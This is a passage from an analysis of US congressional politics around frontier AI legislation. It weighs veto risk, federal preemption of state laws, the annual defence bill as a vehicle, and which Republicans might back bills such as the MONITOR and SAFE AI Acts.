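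Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to hold many more hearings on how Nvidia's chips reached China. The scandal might make members of both parties more willing to regulate the AI industry, or the hearings might use up the time committees would need for these bills.

### Whether only light rules could survive a veto

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Democrats should consider the president's veto when deciding what to attempt. Some members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, he writes, but the administration prefers light regulation and the president can veto any bill. He therefore sees an opening for light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

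Democrats cannot ignore Trump's veto. A licensing law on the MONITOR Act's model would probably need either his signature or dozens of Republican votes to override him, and he called fears about AI a "hoax" in September. But his administration has not consistently followed its stated preference. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and later asked six companies to hire safety auditors. Trump might more readily accept a law that gives his officials strict powers than one that strictly limits what they can do.

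The argument also depends on a light law having enough support to pass. When Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in 2025, he wanted it to override state laws. A light federal law that left California, New York and Illinois free to go further would give him and the industry little of what they had asked for. But many Democrats would oppose one that overrode those states' laws, as they did the draft Great American AI Act in June. There may be no compromise that 60 senators and the president would all accept.

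Democrats could instead attach a few frontier AI measures to a bill that the president needs, as House Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025. The annual defence bill is the obvious choice. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal the law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts, and Congress overrode him. But members wanted that bill for many other reasons, and might have dropped an AI provision from it to avoid the fight.

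Republican support is therefore the best sign to watch in 2027. Trahan says she is still talking to Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill with her, but he has not joined the new version. He had sought preemption from the beginning, so she might have to restore some of it to win him back. Maloy, by contrast, praised the SAFE AI Act because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", which suggests that some Republicans would support a federal floor for the same reason that many Republican governors opposed the 2025 moratorium.

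Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has urged his party to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move quickly. His argument is about winning the 2028 election, so it may persuade colleagues who don't share his view of the danger. In early December, Maloy was still the only Republican backing any of the three bills, and the MONITOR Act had no Republican support in the Senate.
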